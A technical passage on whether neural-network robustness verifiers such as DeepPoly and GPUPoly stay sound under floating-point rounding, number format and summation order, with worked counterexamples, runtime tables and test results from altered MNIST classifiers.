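where the analyzer evaluates both expressions in interval arithmetic with outward rounding. For x in [−1, 2], both are 2/3 over the reals. In double precision, each becomes an interval between two neighbouring numbers, 2⁻⁵³ apart. At x = −1 the exact line has height 0, while the rounded bound allows values up to μ⁺ − ψ⁻ = 2⁻⁵³. The exact slope and offset lie in their intervals, so the rounded bound never falls below the exact line.

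**Weighted sums.** Backsubstitution over the reals chooses between a neuron's lower and upper bound according to the sign of its coefficient. An interval coefficient may not have a definite sign, so there are three cases. For a lower bound, a term [w⁻, w⁺]xⱼ becomes

- [w⁻, w⁺] times the lower linear bound of xⱼ, if w⁻ ≥ 0;
- [w⁻, w⁺] times the upper linear bound of xⱼ, if w⁺ ≤ 0;
- the lower end of [w⁻, w⁺] × [lⱼ, uⱼ], if the coefficient interval has zero in its interior.

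The last case replaces the term with a constant, because each linear bound is valid for only one sign of the coefficient, so neither would be safe there. The rules for an upper bound mirror these.

Rounding alone can trigger the fallback. Suppose a value h reaches the output along two paths, one with weights 0.1 and 0.3 and the other with weights 0.3 and −0.1. The two contributions cancel over the reals. But the product of the weights is not representable in double precision, so the analyzer encloses it between two neighbouring doubles, 2⁻⁵⁸ apart. Subtracting this interval from itself gives [−2⁻⁵⁸, 2⁻⁵⁸] as the coefficient of h. If h lies in [0, 2], the term contributes −2⁻⁵⁷ to the lower bound.

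The loss is tiny because h has a small range. Chen and colleagues faced the same kind of uncertainty in general polyhedra and could lose an entire inequality when a variable had no finite bound. In a network with bounded inputs, every neuron has finite numerical bounds, so the fallback returns a finite constant unless the analyzer's arithmetic overflows.

For sigmoid and tanh, the analyzer also computes the slope λ as an interval, which causes a problem that ReLU does not have. When the input range is entirely to the left of zero, the line through both endpoints should lie above the curve. If rounding makes a line from the left endpoint slightly too flat, it crosses the curve before reaching the right endpoint, and the upper bound is too low for inputs beyond the crossing.

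Singh and colleagues report that this happens often when the perturbation is small. It happens because λ divides one small difference by another. For the sigmoid near x = −1 with u − l = 10⁻¹², the two function values differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while neighbouring double-precision numbers near those values are about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart. An error of one such gap in each value can change the slope by about 0.06%.

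DeepPoly checks for this case and, when it occurs, replaces the lower linear bound with the constant g(l), rounded down, and the upper bound with g(u), rounded up. The resulting box does not capture how the output depends on the input, but it is only as tall as the function's range on [l, u]. Its soundness depends on correctly rounded function values, which ordinary libraries do not guarantee, and Singh and colleagues do not say how they obtain them.

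### A network that computes x + 1 − x

These rules cover the analyzer's own rounding. At every step, the interval coefficients contain real coefficients for which the bound holds, so the final bounds are sound for the real-valued network. A very small network shows that they need not be sound for the executed one. It has one input x and computes

h₁ = x + 1, h₂ = x, output = h₁ − h₂.

Let x = 2⁵³. The network then computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, the sum used earlier to illustrate summation order. The result is 1 in real arithmetic but 0 in double precision.

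Backsubstitution replaces h₁ by x + 1 and h₂ by x. The coefficients of x, 1 and −1, sum to exactly 0, leaving the constant 1. None of these operations rounds, so outward rounding does not widen the bounds. The result is [1, 1], which excludes the executed output.

The failure comes from collecting the two x terms. In the floating-point version, Singh and colleagues define the enclosed set as the floating-point points that satisfy the linear bounds when evaluated with outward rounding. At x = 2⁵³, x + 1 evaluates to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], which contains the executed value of h₁. The executed values of x, h₁, h₂ and the output therefore all satisfy the stored bounds. Evaluating (x + 1) − x without simplifying it would also be safe and would return [0, 2].

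Backsubstitution must combine the terms for each neuron, since each step needs a single coefficient per neuron to decide which bound to insert. But cancelling x − x inside (x + 1) − x regroups the sum, which is invalid because rounded addition is not associative. The executed values therefore satisfy the linear bounds but violate the numerical ones, so the invariant fails. Singh and colleagues prove the invariant for real arithmetic but state no corresponding theorem for the floating-point version.

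Intersecting the result with the bounds obtained from the ranges of h₁ and h₂ would not help either, because those bounds are [0, 2] and their intersection with [1, 1] is still [1, 1].

This can also happen with small inputs. In single precision, let x lie in [1, 2] and let the bias be 2⁻²⁵ instead of 1. The bias is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers in that range, so x + 2⁻²⁵ always rounds back to x. If h₁ and h₂ are the scores of two classes, the executed network returns a tie for every input. Backsubstitution gives a difference of exactly 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸), which is positive, so the analyzer would report that the first class always wins. The discrepancy is small, but a later layer with a large weight could magnify it.

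In the ten-value network above, by contrast, the proof has a margin of 1. All values are at most 5.5, and only a few additions separate the inputs from the outputs, so single-precision rounding could change the scores by a few millionths at most. The conclusion therefore also holds when the network runs in floating point. An analysis without rounding terms is most likely to give a false proof when the margin is comparable to the accumulated rounding error.

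In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot also use outward rounding, in a solver called JET. Their constraints describe each layer as an equation over the reals. Outward rounding ensures that JET never discards a solution of those equations, so the guarantee again applies to the real-valued network.

### Adding the rounding terms

Miné's linearization repairs the example. In double precision, write δ for 2⁻⁵² and m for the smallest positive number. His addition rule gives

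h₁ = [1 − δ, 1 + δ]x + [1 − δ − m, 1 + δ + m],

and h₂ remains x, because copying a value causes no error. This form encloses the executed value of h₁ over the reals, so the analyzer may now use real algebra. Subtracting h₂ leaves

[−δ, δ]x + [1 − δ − m, 1 + δ + m].

At x = 2⁵³, δx is 2, so the difference lies in an interval slightly wider than [−1, 3], which contains the executed result. If the network itself performs the subtraction, that operation also needs a rounding term, which widens the interval to about [−5, 7].

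| Method | Output for x = 2⁵³ |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 1 |
| Execution, rounding to nearest | 0 |
| Ranges of h₁ and h₂ only | [0, 2] |
| Backsubstitution with outward rounding | [1, 1] |
| Backsubstitution with rounding terms | about [−5, 7] |

A classifier usually compares its scores without subtracting them, and a comparison does not round. Only the analyzer uses the difference between two scores in a robustness proof, so that difference needs no rounding term of its own. Max pooling and ReLU need none either, because they return one of their arguments unchanged. The analyzer therefore needs rounding terms for the weighted sums and an allowance for the library's error in sigmoid and tanh.

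These terms are larger in a real layer than in the example. A neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image multiplies 784 pairs of numbers, adds the products and then adds a bias. If it adds from left to right, the first product passes through 785 roundings, counting its own multiplication, and the last passes through three. The first product's coefficient therefore needs a relative widening of about 785 × 2⁻²³, or 9 × 10⁻⁵, in single precision.

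Backsubstitution prevents some of the growth that interval coefficients can cause, because the uncertainty in a neuron cancels whenever its coefficients do, just as the loose bounds on x₁₀ did. Consider the repeated assignment Z = X ⊖ (0.25 ⊗ X) from the comparison with noise symbols. If each repetition is a layer, the analyzer simplifies it to a single coefficient, [0.75 − 1.5δ, 0.75 + 1.5δ], before inserting the bounds of the previous layer. After ten layers, the accumulated rounding error is about 1.1δ for an input in [−1, 1], ignoring underflow. Inserting the earlier form separately into both occurrences of X gave 28δ, and noise symbols gave 0.75δ.

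### The printed formulas and the released code

The DeepPoly paper cites Miné for outward-rounded interval operations, but its formulas do not include his relative error term or his allowance for underflow. For a weighted sum, the formulas enclose each weight and the bias in an interval, [wⱼ⁻, wⱼ⁺] and [v⁻, v⁺]. The network's weights are floating-point numbers, so these intervals are single points if the analyzer can represent those numbers. In the x + 1 − x network, every coefficient the formulas produce is exact.

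The paper nevertheless describes DeepPoly as sound for floating-point arithmetic, and the implementation may do more than the formulas show. Neither the paper nor ETH Zurich's descriptions of its software establish whether it does. Those descriptions list DeepPoly among the domains in ELINA, which ERAN uses for all its analyses, but they do not specify the error terms.

In the later GPU version, Müller and colleagues, who include three of DeepPoly's four developers, handle the network's rounding separately. They first round all interval operations outward, then widen the terms of every sum to cover errors during inference, again citing Miné. They also count the original DeepPoly as floating-point sound. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that the CPU code contains a similar step.

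The x + 1 − x network could be used to test the code. Given the single input 2⁵³ in double precision, an implementation of the printed formulas returns [1, 1], while one that also covers the rounding of x + 1 must return an interval containing 0.

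## GPUPoly: DeepPoly on graphics processors

DeepPoly is too slow for large networks on an ordinary processor. For a convolutional network with 230,000 neurons, it needed a median of 309 seconds per image. In 2021, Müller and colleagues presented GPUPoly, which computes the same bounds on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that applies one operation to thousands of numbers at once. They also explained more fully than DeepPoly's developers how the analyzer allows for rounding in the network itself.

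### Backsubstitution as a chain of matrix products

GPUPoly runs backsubstitution for all the neurons in a layer together. It collects the coefficients in a matrix Mₖ, with one row for each neuron it is bounding and one column for each neuron in the earlier layer k. If the matrix Fₖ holds the weights that compute layer k from layer k − 1, then replacing layer k in every bound is a single matrix product:

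Mₖ₋₁ = MₖFₖ.

A ReLU layer takes less work, because each output depends on only one input. The analyzer multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the bound it inserts.

The ten-value network from the previous section shows the process for the upper bounds on x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆. Inserting the ReLU bounds gives 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 and 0.5x₃ + 1, so the coefficients of x₃ and x₄ are (0.5, 0.5) in the first row and (0.5, 0) in the second. Since x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, the rows of F are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The product has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which means

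x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₈ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.

The 0 in the first row is the cancellation of x₂ that makes the bound on x₇ tight.

As it works back through the layers, GPUPoly also substitutes the numerical bounds it already has for each layer. Each substitution gives a valid bound, and GPUPoly keeps the tightest. For n layers of at most N neurons, the whole analysis takes on the order of n²N³ operations.

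### An interval multiply-add

Programmers normally use highly optimized libraries to multiply matrices on GPUs. GPUPoly can't use these libraries because its coefficients are intervals. A standard library multiplies plain numbers and rounds to nearest, but GPUPoly must round lower ends down and upper ends up. The sign of each weight also determines which end of a coefficient produces the lower end of the product. Müller and colleagues therefore wrote their own multiply-add operation and used Nvidia's Cutlass library only to divide the matrices into blocks.

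The network's weights are plain floating-point numbers, so the basic step multiplies an interval [a, b] by a number w and adds the result to a running sum [s, t]. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examines how the released code does this. Write prev(v) and next(v) for the floating-point numbers just below and just above v. The code rounds the products aw and bw to nearest, then makes two updates:

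- s becomes RD(s + prev(min(aw, bw)));
- t becomes RU(t + next(max(aw, bw))).

RD and RU account for the analyzer's own rounding in the additions. The moves to prev and next allow for rounding during inference, which Müller and colleagues describe as taking the next representable value for the terms of every sum. In the code, the same move must also cover the analyzer's rounding of the product, because the multiplication rounds to nearest. It also allows for underflow, since the neighbours of zero are the smallest positive number and its negative.

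The x + 1 − x network shows the effect. For x = 2⁵³ it returns 0 in double precision, but backsubstitution with outward rounding alone gave [1, 1]. Under GPUPoly's rule, the coefficients 1 and −1 become

- [1 − 2⁻⁵³, 1 + 2⁻⁵²] and
- [−1 − 2⁻⁵², −1 + 2⁻⁵³],

which add up to [−3 × 2⁻⁵³, 3 × 2⁻⁵³]. Multiplying by 2⁵³ and adding the bias gives about [−2, 4], which contains the executed result.

The rule also prevents the false proof in the single-precision version, where x lies in [1, 2] and the bias is 2⁻²⁵. The leftover coefficient of x now contributes up to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ in either direction, more than ten times the bias, so the analyzer cannot prove that the first class always wins.

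### The stated guarantee and its overhead

Müller and colleagues say the output of a sound analysis should contain "all results possible under different rounding modes and execution orders of operations". On their conference poster, they say that GPUPoly accounts for rounding both in its own computations and during inference. They therefore claim that the analysis is sound for the network as executed, regardless of the order in which it performs additions.

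They support the claim by describing the rule and citing Miné, and give no theorem of their own. Miné's theorem covers only one summation order, so the claim about execution orders goes further than the work they cite. The example above has only one rounded addition, but a neuron with hundreds of inputs performs hundreds, and the rule moves each term by only one step.

The guarantee also depends on the number format. GPUPoly can run in double or single precision, and Murray points out that the size of its outward step matches the format of the analysis. The guarantee from a double-precision analysis therefore applies to a network that runs in double precision. ERAN always passes double-precision data to GPUPoly, even if the user will deploy the network in single precision.

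Müller and colleagues report that guarding against rounding takes twice as much memory and more than twice as many arithmetic operations. Memory doubles because every coefficient needs two numbers. An ordinary multiply-add takes one multiplication and one addition, while the one in GPUPoly's code takes two of each, plus a minimum, a maximum and two moves to a neighbouring floating-point number. These factors don't measure running time, and Müller and colleagues did not time a version without the safeguards.

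### Dependence sets

The extra memory matters because a GPU has much less memory than a server. For example, a full coefficient matrix between two layers of 65,536 neurons would have 4.3 billion entries. With two double-precision numbers per entry, it would need 69 GB, but the GPU in the 2021 experiments had 16 GB.

Most of those entries would be zero in a convolutional network, where each neuron reads only a small window of the layer before it. GPUPoly stores coefficients only for the neurons that can affect the one it is bounding, which Müller and colleagues call its dependence set. This set is a rectangular block covering all channels of the layer. If the block is W neurons wide at one layer, its width at the layer before is

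(W − 1)s + f,

where f is the width of the convolution window and s is the distance the window moves from one neuron to the next. With f = 3 and s = 1, the width grows from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and 9 over four layers. In a layer of 32 × 32 positions, the block then covers 81 of 1,024, or about 8%.

The CPU version of DeepPoly also skips zeros, but it stores each remaining coefficient with the index of its neuron. Such lists are hard for a GPU to process in parallel. Because a dependence set is a contiguous block at a known position, GPUPoly can pack the set's coefficients into a small, dense matrix and apply its multiply-add to that matrix. If the matrix is still too large, GPUPoly processes a few rows at a time.

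A residual network has layers that split into two branches and later rejoin. GPUPoly carries the bounds back through each branch separately, then adds the two sets of coefficients where the branches meet.

### Early termination

The second technique skips backsubstitution for neurons that would not benefit from it. Once the analyzer has determined the sign of a ReLU's input, DeepPoly's bounds on the output are exact, and tighter bounds on that input would not improve them.

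GPUPoly first computes rough ranges for all neurons with interval analysis. At each ReLU layer, it removes the rows for neurons whose sign is known and runs backsubstitution on the rest. During backsubstitution, it rechecks the bounds and removes more rows as the signs of their neurons become known. It then updates the rough ranges of the later layers. Müller and colleagues state that this gives the same result as running every backsubstitution to the end.

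In the ten-value network, interval analysis over the reals puts x₇ = x₅ + x₆ in [0, 4]. DeepPoly uses backsubstitution to reduce the upper bound to 3. GPUPoly can skip this backsubstitution because x₇ is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The proof that x₁₁ is greater than x₁₂ does not use the upper bound on x₇.

How much time this saves depends on how the network was trained. Training methods such as DiffAI produce networks in which few neurons have an undetermined sign, so GPUPoly can often stop almost immediately. When it can't, analyzing an image may take orders of magnitude longer than the median.

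### Runtimes in 2021

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly on an Nvidia Tesla V100 with DeepPoly on a 14-core processor, using the first 500 test images. The two analyzers were equally precise. The last column shows the ratios of the median times.

| Dataset | Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 500 | 3,010 | normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 900 |
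| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 537 µs | 22,000 |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,000 | normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR10 | 6 × 500 | 3,010 | normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 730 µs | 52,000 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The largest speedups are partly due to early termination, which the CPU version of DeepPoly did not use. On the normally trained networks, where early termination helps less, GPUPoly was about 900 to 1,900 times faster. The paper's text gives a maximum speedup of 250 times for these networks, which does not match its table.

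Müller and colleagues also tested residual networks, which were larger, on the first 1,000 CIFAR10 test images. The analyzer attempts a proof only for images that the network classifies correctly. Some of these networks were trained against attacks simulated with projected gradient descent (PGD). This training makes a network harder to fool but not necessarily easier to verify.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | Verified | Median time |
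|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The best-known result is a median of 34.5 milliseconds on ResNet34, which has nearly one million neurons, but this network classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly. How a network is trained greatly affects the runtime. The two ResNet18 networks in the table have the same number of neurons, yet the PGD-trained one took over 20,000 times as long, even with a much smaller ε. On their poster, Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly has no speed advantage over DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks.

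The version of the abstract in the University of Illinois's publication list gives about 22 seconds for the million-neuron network instead of 34.5 milliseconds, with no explanation of the difference.

### GPUPoly since 2021

GPUPoly remains available in ERAN, ETH Zurich's robustness analyzer for neural networks. ERAN also uses it as the first stage of PRIMA (2022), a more precise method that adds constraints linking several neurons. For convolutional networks, PRIMA refines GPUPoly's bounds with linear or mixed-integer programming. The final verdict then depends on a solver that ETH Zurich's floating-point guarantee does not cover.

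Other developers have built GPU verifiers on standard machine-learning software. The auto_LiRPA library, for example, computes DeepPoly's bounds and others for networks defined in PyTorch. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this library, and Murray lists it among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computations.

Murray reran GPUPoly in 2026 on five fully connected image classifiers, after minor repairs to its build files. In double precision, it averaged 104 to 631 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A10, depending on the network. Removing the allowance for the network's rounding changed no verdicts. In single precision, GPUPoly verified almost nothing on four of the five networks, because its own outward rounding accumulated during backsubstitution.

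## What happens when summation order or number format changes

Müller and colleagues claim that GPUPoly's bounds hold for every summation order, but Miné's theorem, which they cite, covers only one order. Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that bounds computed for one order can exclude the result of another, even when the bounds include Miné's rounding terms. They also tested ten verifier configurations on networks whose behavior depends on number format or summation order.

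The proofs use the sum of a list of fixed numbers. Every neuron computes a sum, so a failure on sums carries over to networks. In the model, an environment has one number format, one rounding mode, and a set of allowed expression trees. An expression tree specifies which two numbers the software adds at each step, so (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are different trees. Let L and U be the smallest and largest results that the allowed trees can produce. An interval [a, b] is sound for the executed sum only if a ≤ L and U ≤ b.

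### Bounds along a single order

Suppose an analyzer evaluates the sum along one tree using interval arithmetic with outward rounding in the network's own format. By Proposition 6.1, the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. Its lower bound is also at most L if the tree produces L, and its upper bound is at least U if the tree produces U. The proof is the monotonicity argument given earlier for intervals. If the environment has only one tree, that tree produces both L and U, so an analyzer that follows it is sound.

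By Proposition 6.2, if an environment allows every tree, then whatever its rounding mode, there are an input and a tree for which the interval misses L or U. The proof uses only the numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision. Every step of the tree (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ is exact, so the analyzer returns the single point 2⁵³ + 2. Software that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately rounds back to 2⁵³ both times, or returns 2⁵³ + 4 under rounding toward +∞. Both results lie outside the interval.

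An analyzer could avoid the problem if it knew which tree produces L. Proposition 6.3 shows that adding the largest numbers first does not always produce L, even though the small numbers tend to vanish in that order. For example, with rounding to nearest, adding three copies of 1.25 to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³ + 6, because each addition rounds up to the next representable number, 2 higher. Adding the three copies together first gives 3.75, and adding that to 2⁵³ gives a smaller result, 2⁵³ + 4.

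### Nine ones and 2⁵³

These intervals contain no allowance beyond outward rounding. For two intervals A and B, Miné's addition rule also widens the sum in both directions by

2⁻ᵖ·|A| + 2⁻ᵖ·|B| + m,

where |A| is the largest magnitude in A, and p and m have the same meaning as before. The wider intervals keep the guarantee of Proposition 6.1, which is Proposition 6.4. Proposition 6.5 is the negative counterpart: even with this widening, there are inputs and trees for which the interval misses L or U.

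For rounding to nearest, the proof uses nine ones and 2⁵³ in double precision, so p = 52. Let the analyzer add them in increasing order:

1. Adding the nine ones gives an interval around 9. Eight additions have widened it, by about 10⁻¹⁴ in total, so its lower end is 9 − d with d very small.
2. Adding 2⁵³ gives a lower end of 2⁵³ + 9 − d. Representable numbers above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so rounding down gives 2⁵³ + 8.
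3. The widening for the operand 2⁵³ is 2⁻⁵² × 2⁵³ = 2, which lowers the bound to 2⁵³ + 6.
4. The widening for the other operand is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Subtracting it and rounding down still costs a whole gap, so the bound falls to 2⁵³ + 4.
5. The last term, m, is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Szász and colleagues leave the bound near 2⁵³ + 4. If the analyzer rounds this subtraction down too, the bound becomes 2⁵³ + 2.

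Software that adds in decreasing order starts with 2⁵³. Each of the nine additions of 1 produces a tie that rounds back to 2⁵³, so the program returns 2⁵³, which is below the analyzer's lower bound in either version. With eight ones, the three downward roundings would have brought the bound to exactly 2⁵³, so nine is the smallest number of ones that causes this failure however the analyzer treats the last step. Under rounding toward +∞, nine copies of 1.1 produce a similar failure at the upper bound.

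Miné's terms fail for the same reason as in the earlier sum of 1, 1, 1 and 2⁵³. The analyzer adds the ones first, so it allows an error of about 2 only for the single addition that involves 2⁵³. The program starts with 2⁵³, so it rounds a number of that size nine times and loses 1 each time. If the analyzer had also started with 2⁵³, it would have allowed an error of 2 at each of the nine additions, and its interval would have contained the program's result.

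### GPUPoly's rule applied to the same sum

Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but its published rule is simple enough to apply by hand. The rule moves every term one representable number outward before an outward-rounded addition.

For the lower bound, each 1 becomes 1 − 2⁻⁵³ and 2⁵³ becomes 2⁵³ − 1. If the analyzer adds the ones first, it gets slightly less than 9. Adding 2⁵³ − 1 gives slightly less than 2⁵³ + 8, which rounds down to 2⁵³ + 6. The interval therefore excludes 2⁵³, the result of summing in decreasing order. With a hundred ones, the lower bound rises to 2⁵³ + 98, while the program that starts with 2⁵³ still returns 2⁵³.

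If GPUPoly itself starts with 2⁵³, the lower bound begins at 2⁵³ − 1. Each of the nine additions of 1 − 2⁻⁵³, rounded down, returns 2⁵³ − 1 again, so the interval contains the program's result. Whether the interval contains the result in this case therefore depends on the order in which GPUPoly adds.

The published rule therefore does not support the claim about execution orders. The same claim appears in a source code comment, which describes a user who computes "in any order for additions". Murray, who quotes the comment, explains that the rule is sound for the analyzer's own order because each addition in the analysis rounds outward in the same format and so, by monotonicity, covers the corresponding addition in the network. For other orders, Murray takes the developers' claim as given, but the nine-ones sum is a counterexample.

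### Tests on altered networks

To test whether verifiers miss such cases in practice, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behavior depends on the arithmetic of the software that runs it. The altered networks classify 98.11% of the test images correctly in most environments, but their accuracy falls to 0.11% in an environment with the targeted number format or summation order. A verifier that accounts for that environment must not certify any image as robust.

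Two networks are sensitive to the number format, one failing in single precision and the other in double. Three more, Order1, Order2 and Order3, are sensitive to the summation order. They differ in how likely a verifier is to cover the bad output by chance. Plain interval arithmetic that sums from left to right covers it for Order1 but not for Order2, where many other orders would. For Order3, almost no order would cover it.

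Szász and colleagues ran the order networks in eight environments, covering every combination of machine-learning library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (1 or 10 images). Order1 failed in five environments, Order2 in one, and Order3 in none. With PyTorch on the GPU, Order1 misclassified images given one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten. Changing only the batch size can therefore change the summation order.

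They then gave each verifier the first 100 MNIST test images, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. In the table, "pass" means the verifier certified no images, and "fail" means it certified images despite the altered behavior. MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are complete verifiers that split a problem into cases and compute linear bounds for each.

| Verifier | Format | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
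| DeepZ | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| DeepPoly | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| RefineZono, RefinePoly | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| MIPVerify | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| MN-BaB | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| β-CROWN, three configurations | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| GCP-CROWN | fail | pass | fail | fail |

On both the format test and Order3, DeepPoly certified 96 of the 100 images and DeepZ certified 94, the same as on the unaltered classifier.

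Szász and colleagues call the passes on Order2 lucky accidents and suggest that those verifiers compute wider intervals or happen to add in a different order. The sizes of the errors are evidence for wider intervals. Different summation orders give results that are 2 apart in Order2 and 512 apart in Order3. Near 2⁵³, Miné's terms widen the bounds by at least 2 at every addition, which covers the difference in Order2 even when adding from left to right. A few such terms cannot cover the difference in Order3. An analyzer that uses Miné's terms and adds from left to right should therefore pass Order2 and fail Order3, as all four ERAN configurations did.

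The test result also bears on whether DeepPoly's code contains rounding terms that the formulas in its paper lack. Szász and colleagues write that the implementations of both DeepZ and DeepPoly add Miné's error terms, but their proofs treat DeepPoly as plain interval arithmetic, which would have failed Order2 if it summed from left to right. The result is consistent with their description of the code, although a different summation order inside the analyzer could also explain it.

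Of the two failures of DeepZ and DeepPoly, the one involving number format is more serious in practice. The format test exposed a wrong verdict about software that Szász and colleagues actually ran, in single precision. For Order3, the verdict is wrong only for summation orders that none of their eight environments used. They argue that a verifier should still account for every order, because it is very hard to list the orders that a complex environment can use. They also say that their alterations would be easy to detect and that their aim was theoretical. The tests therefore refute a general guarantee but do not measure how often ordinary networks receive false proofs. For evidence closer to ordinary use, Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced misclassified inputs by changing only the order of additions.

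### The format that the analyzer assumes

The format failure has a known remedy, because Miné's rounding terms take the number format as a parameter. The failing DeepZ and DeepPoly configurations computed in double precision, but the network misbehaved in single precision. The two formats can give different results for the same sum. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

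In single precision (p = 23), the interval for 2²⁴ + 1 runs from just below 2²⁴ − 1 to just above 2²⁴ + 3, as shown earlier. Subtracting 2²⁴ moves it to about [−1, 3]. The subtraction also rounds, and because each operand is close to 2²⁴, this widens the interval by another 2 + 2 = 4 on each side, to about [−5, 7], which contains both 0 and 1.

With p = 52, the widening for an operand of that size is 2⁻²⁸. The final interval is 1 ± 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which excludes the single-precision result. As in Miné's design, p must be chosen for the network's format, regardless of the format the analyzer uses.

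If a network might run in either format, an analyzer can cover both by choosing p = 23, but this widens the bounds. Converting the network to a coarser format can also change its weights, so the analyzer has to use the converted weights or enclose each weight in an interval that contains its original and converted values.

No choice of p solves the problem of order. In the nine-ones example, p already matched the program.

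### A bound for every summation order

Floating-point addition is non-associative only because it rounds, though Szász and colleagues attribute the difficulty to non-associativity and explicitly not to rounding errors. Without rounding, every summation order would give the same sum, so a bound on the distance from that exact sum can cover all orders at once.

Numerical analysts have long used such a bound. With rounding to nearest, the computer returns (a + b)(1 + δ) for a + b, with |δ| at most u, the unit roundoff. Underflow needs no extra term here, because a sum in the range near zero is exact. Now follow one term, xᵢ, from its place in the expression tree to the final result. Every addition on the way multiplies it by one factor of the form 1 + δ. A sum of n terms has n − 1 additions, so xᵢ collects at most n − 1 factors, whatever the tree looks like. The computed result is therefore

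Σ xᵢ(1 + θᵢ), with |θᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1,

and its distance from the exact sum is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · Σ|xᵢ|, or about (n − 1)u · Σ|xᵢ|.

Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, proved that (n − 1)u · Σ|xᵢ| bounds the rounding error of a sum of n terms, for any n and any summation order, provided that nothing overflows.

Their proof is by induction and looks at the last addition, which joins a partial sum of n₁ terms to one of n₂ terms. Let A and B be the sums of the magnitudes in the two groups. By the induction hypothesis, the errors so far are at most (n₁ − 1)uA and (n₂ − 1)uB. Subtracting these from the total allowance leaves u(n₂A + n₁B) for the last rounding, and there are two cases to check:

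- If one group is tiny, say B ≤ uA, the relative error bound is too crude. But rounding to nearest never moves a sum by more than its smaller operand, because the larger operand is itself a representable number. The smaller operand is at most B + (n₂ − 1)uB, which is at most n₂uA.
- If neither group is that small, the last error is at most u times the size of the sum it rounds. Since uA < B and uB < A, that size is at most n₂A + n₁B even with the earlier errors included.

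For nine ones and 2⁵³, n − 1 is 9, u is 2⁻⁵³ and the magnitudes add up to 2⁵³ + 9. The bound is

9 × 2⁻⁵³ × (2⁵³ + 9) = 9 + 81 × 2⁻⁵³.

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 9, and summing in decreasing order gives 2⁵³, so the actual error is 9. The bound exceeds this error by about 10⁻¹⁴.

The margin is small because the nine-ones example, where Miné's terms fail, is the worst possible case for a sum of ten numbers of that total size. Lange and Rump's *Sharp estimates for perturbation errors in summations* replaces the factor (n − 1)u with the slightly smaller (n − 1)u/(1 + (n − 1)u), for sums of up to 1 + 1/(2u) numbers, which is about 8.4 million in single precision. It shows that adding 1, u, u, …, u from left to right reaches this bound exactly. The nine-ones example is this sum multiplied by 2⁵³, and the bound for it is exactly 9.

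The table compares the lower bounds that the rules give for the nine-ones sum. An interval contains the result of summing in decreasing order only if its lower bound is at most 2⁵³.

| Rule | Order the analyzer follows | Lower bound | Contains 2⁵³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding only | ones first | 2⁵³ + 8 | no |
| GPUPoly's rule | ones first | 2⁵³ + 6 | no |
| Miné's rounding terms | ones first | about 2⁵³ + 4 | no |
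| GPUPoly's rule | 2⁵³ first | 2⁵³ − 1 | yes |
| Miné's rounding terms | 2⁵³ first | below 2⁵³ | yes |
| Bound for every order | any | 2⁵³ − 1 | yes |

### Finding the extremes and enclosing them

Szász and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing soundness is likely to take too much computation to be practical when the order is unknown. By Proposition 6.1, interval arithmetic is safe if it follows the trees that produce L and U, so the analyzer has to find those trees. They conjecture that this search is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. As support, they cite a similar problem that Kao and Wang proved NP-hard in 2000, which is to find the order with the smallest worst-case error for a sum of positive and negative numbers.

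The conjecture may well be true, but a sound analyzer needs only a number at or below L and another at or above U. Abstract interpretation uses such loose bounds everywhere else. DeepPoly, for example, computes an upper bound on a neuron's value rather than its true maximum. The bound that holds for every summation order is loose in the same way, and computing it takes one pass over the terms.

Szász and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They grant that good approximations of the extremes might exist, but they want to rule out mistakes completely because an attacker could exploit any that remain. Their objection applies to an estimate that could fall on the wrong side of L or U. The error bound always falls on the safe side, so it can make a verdict less informative but cannot make it false.

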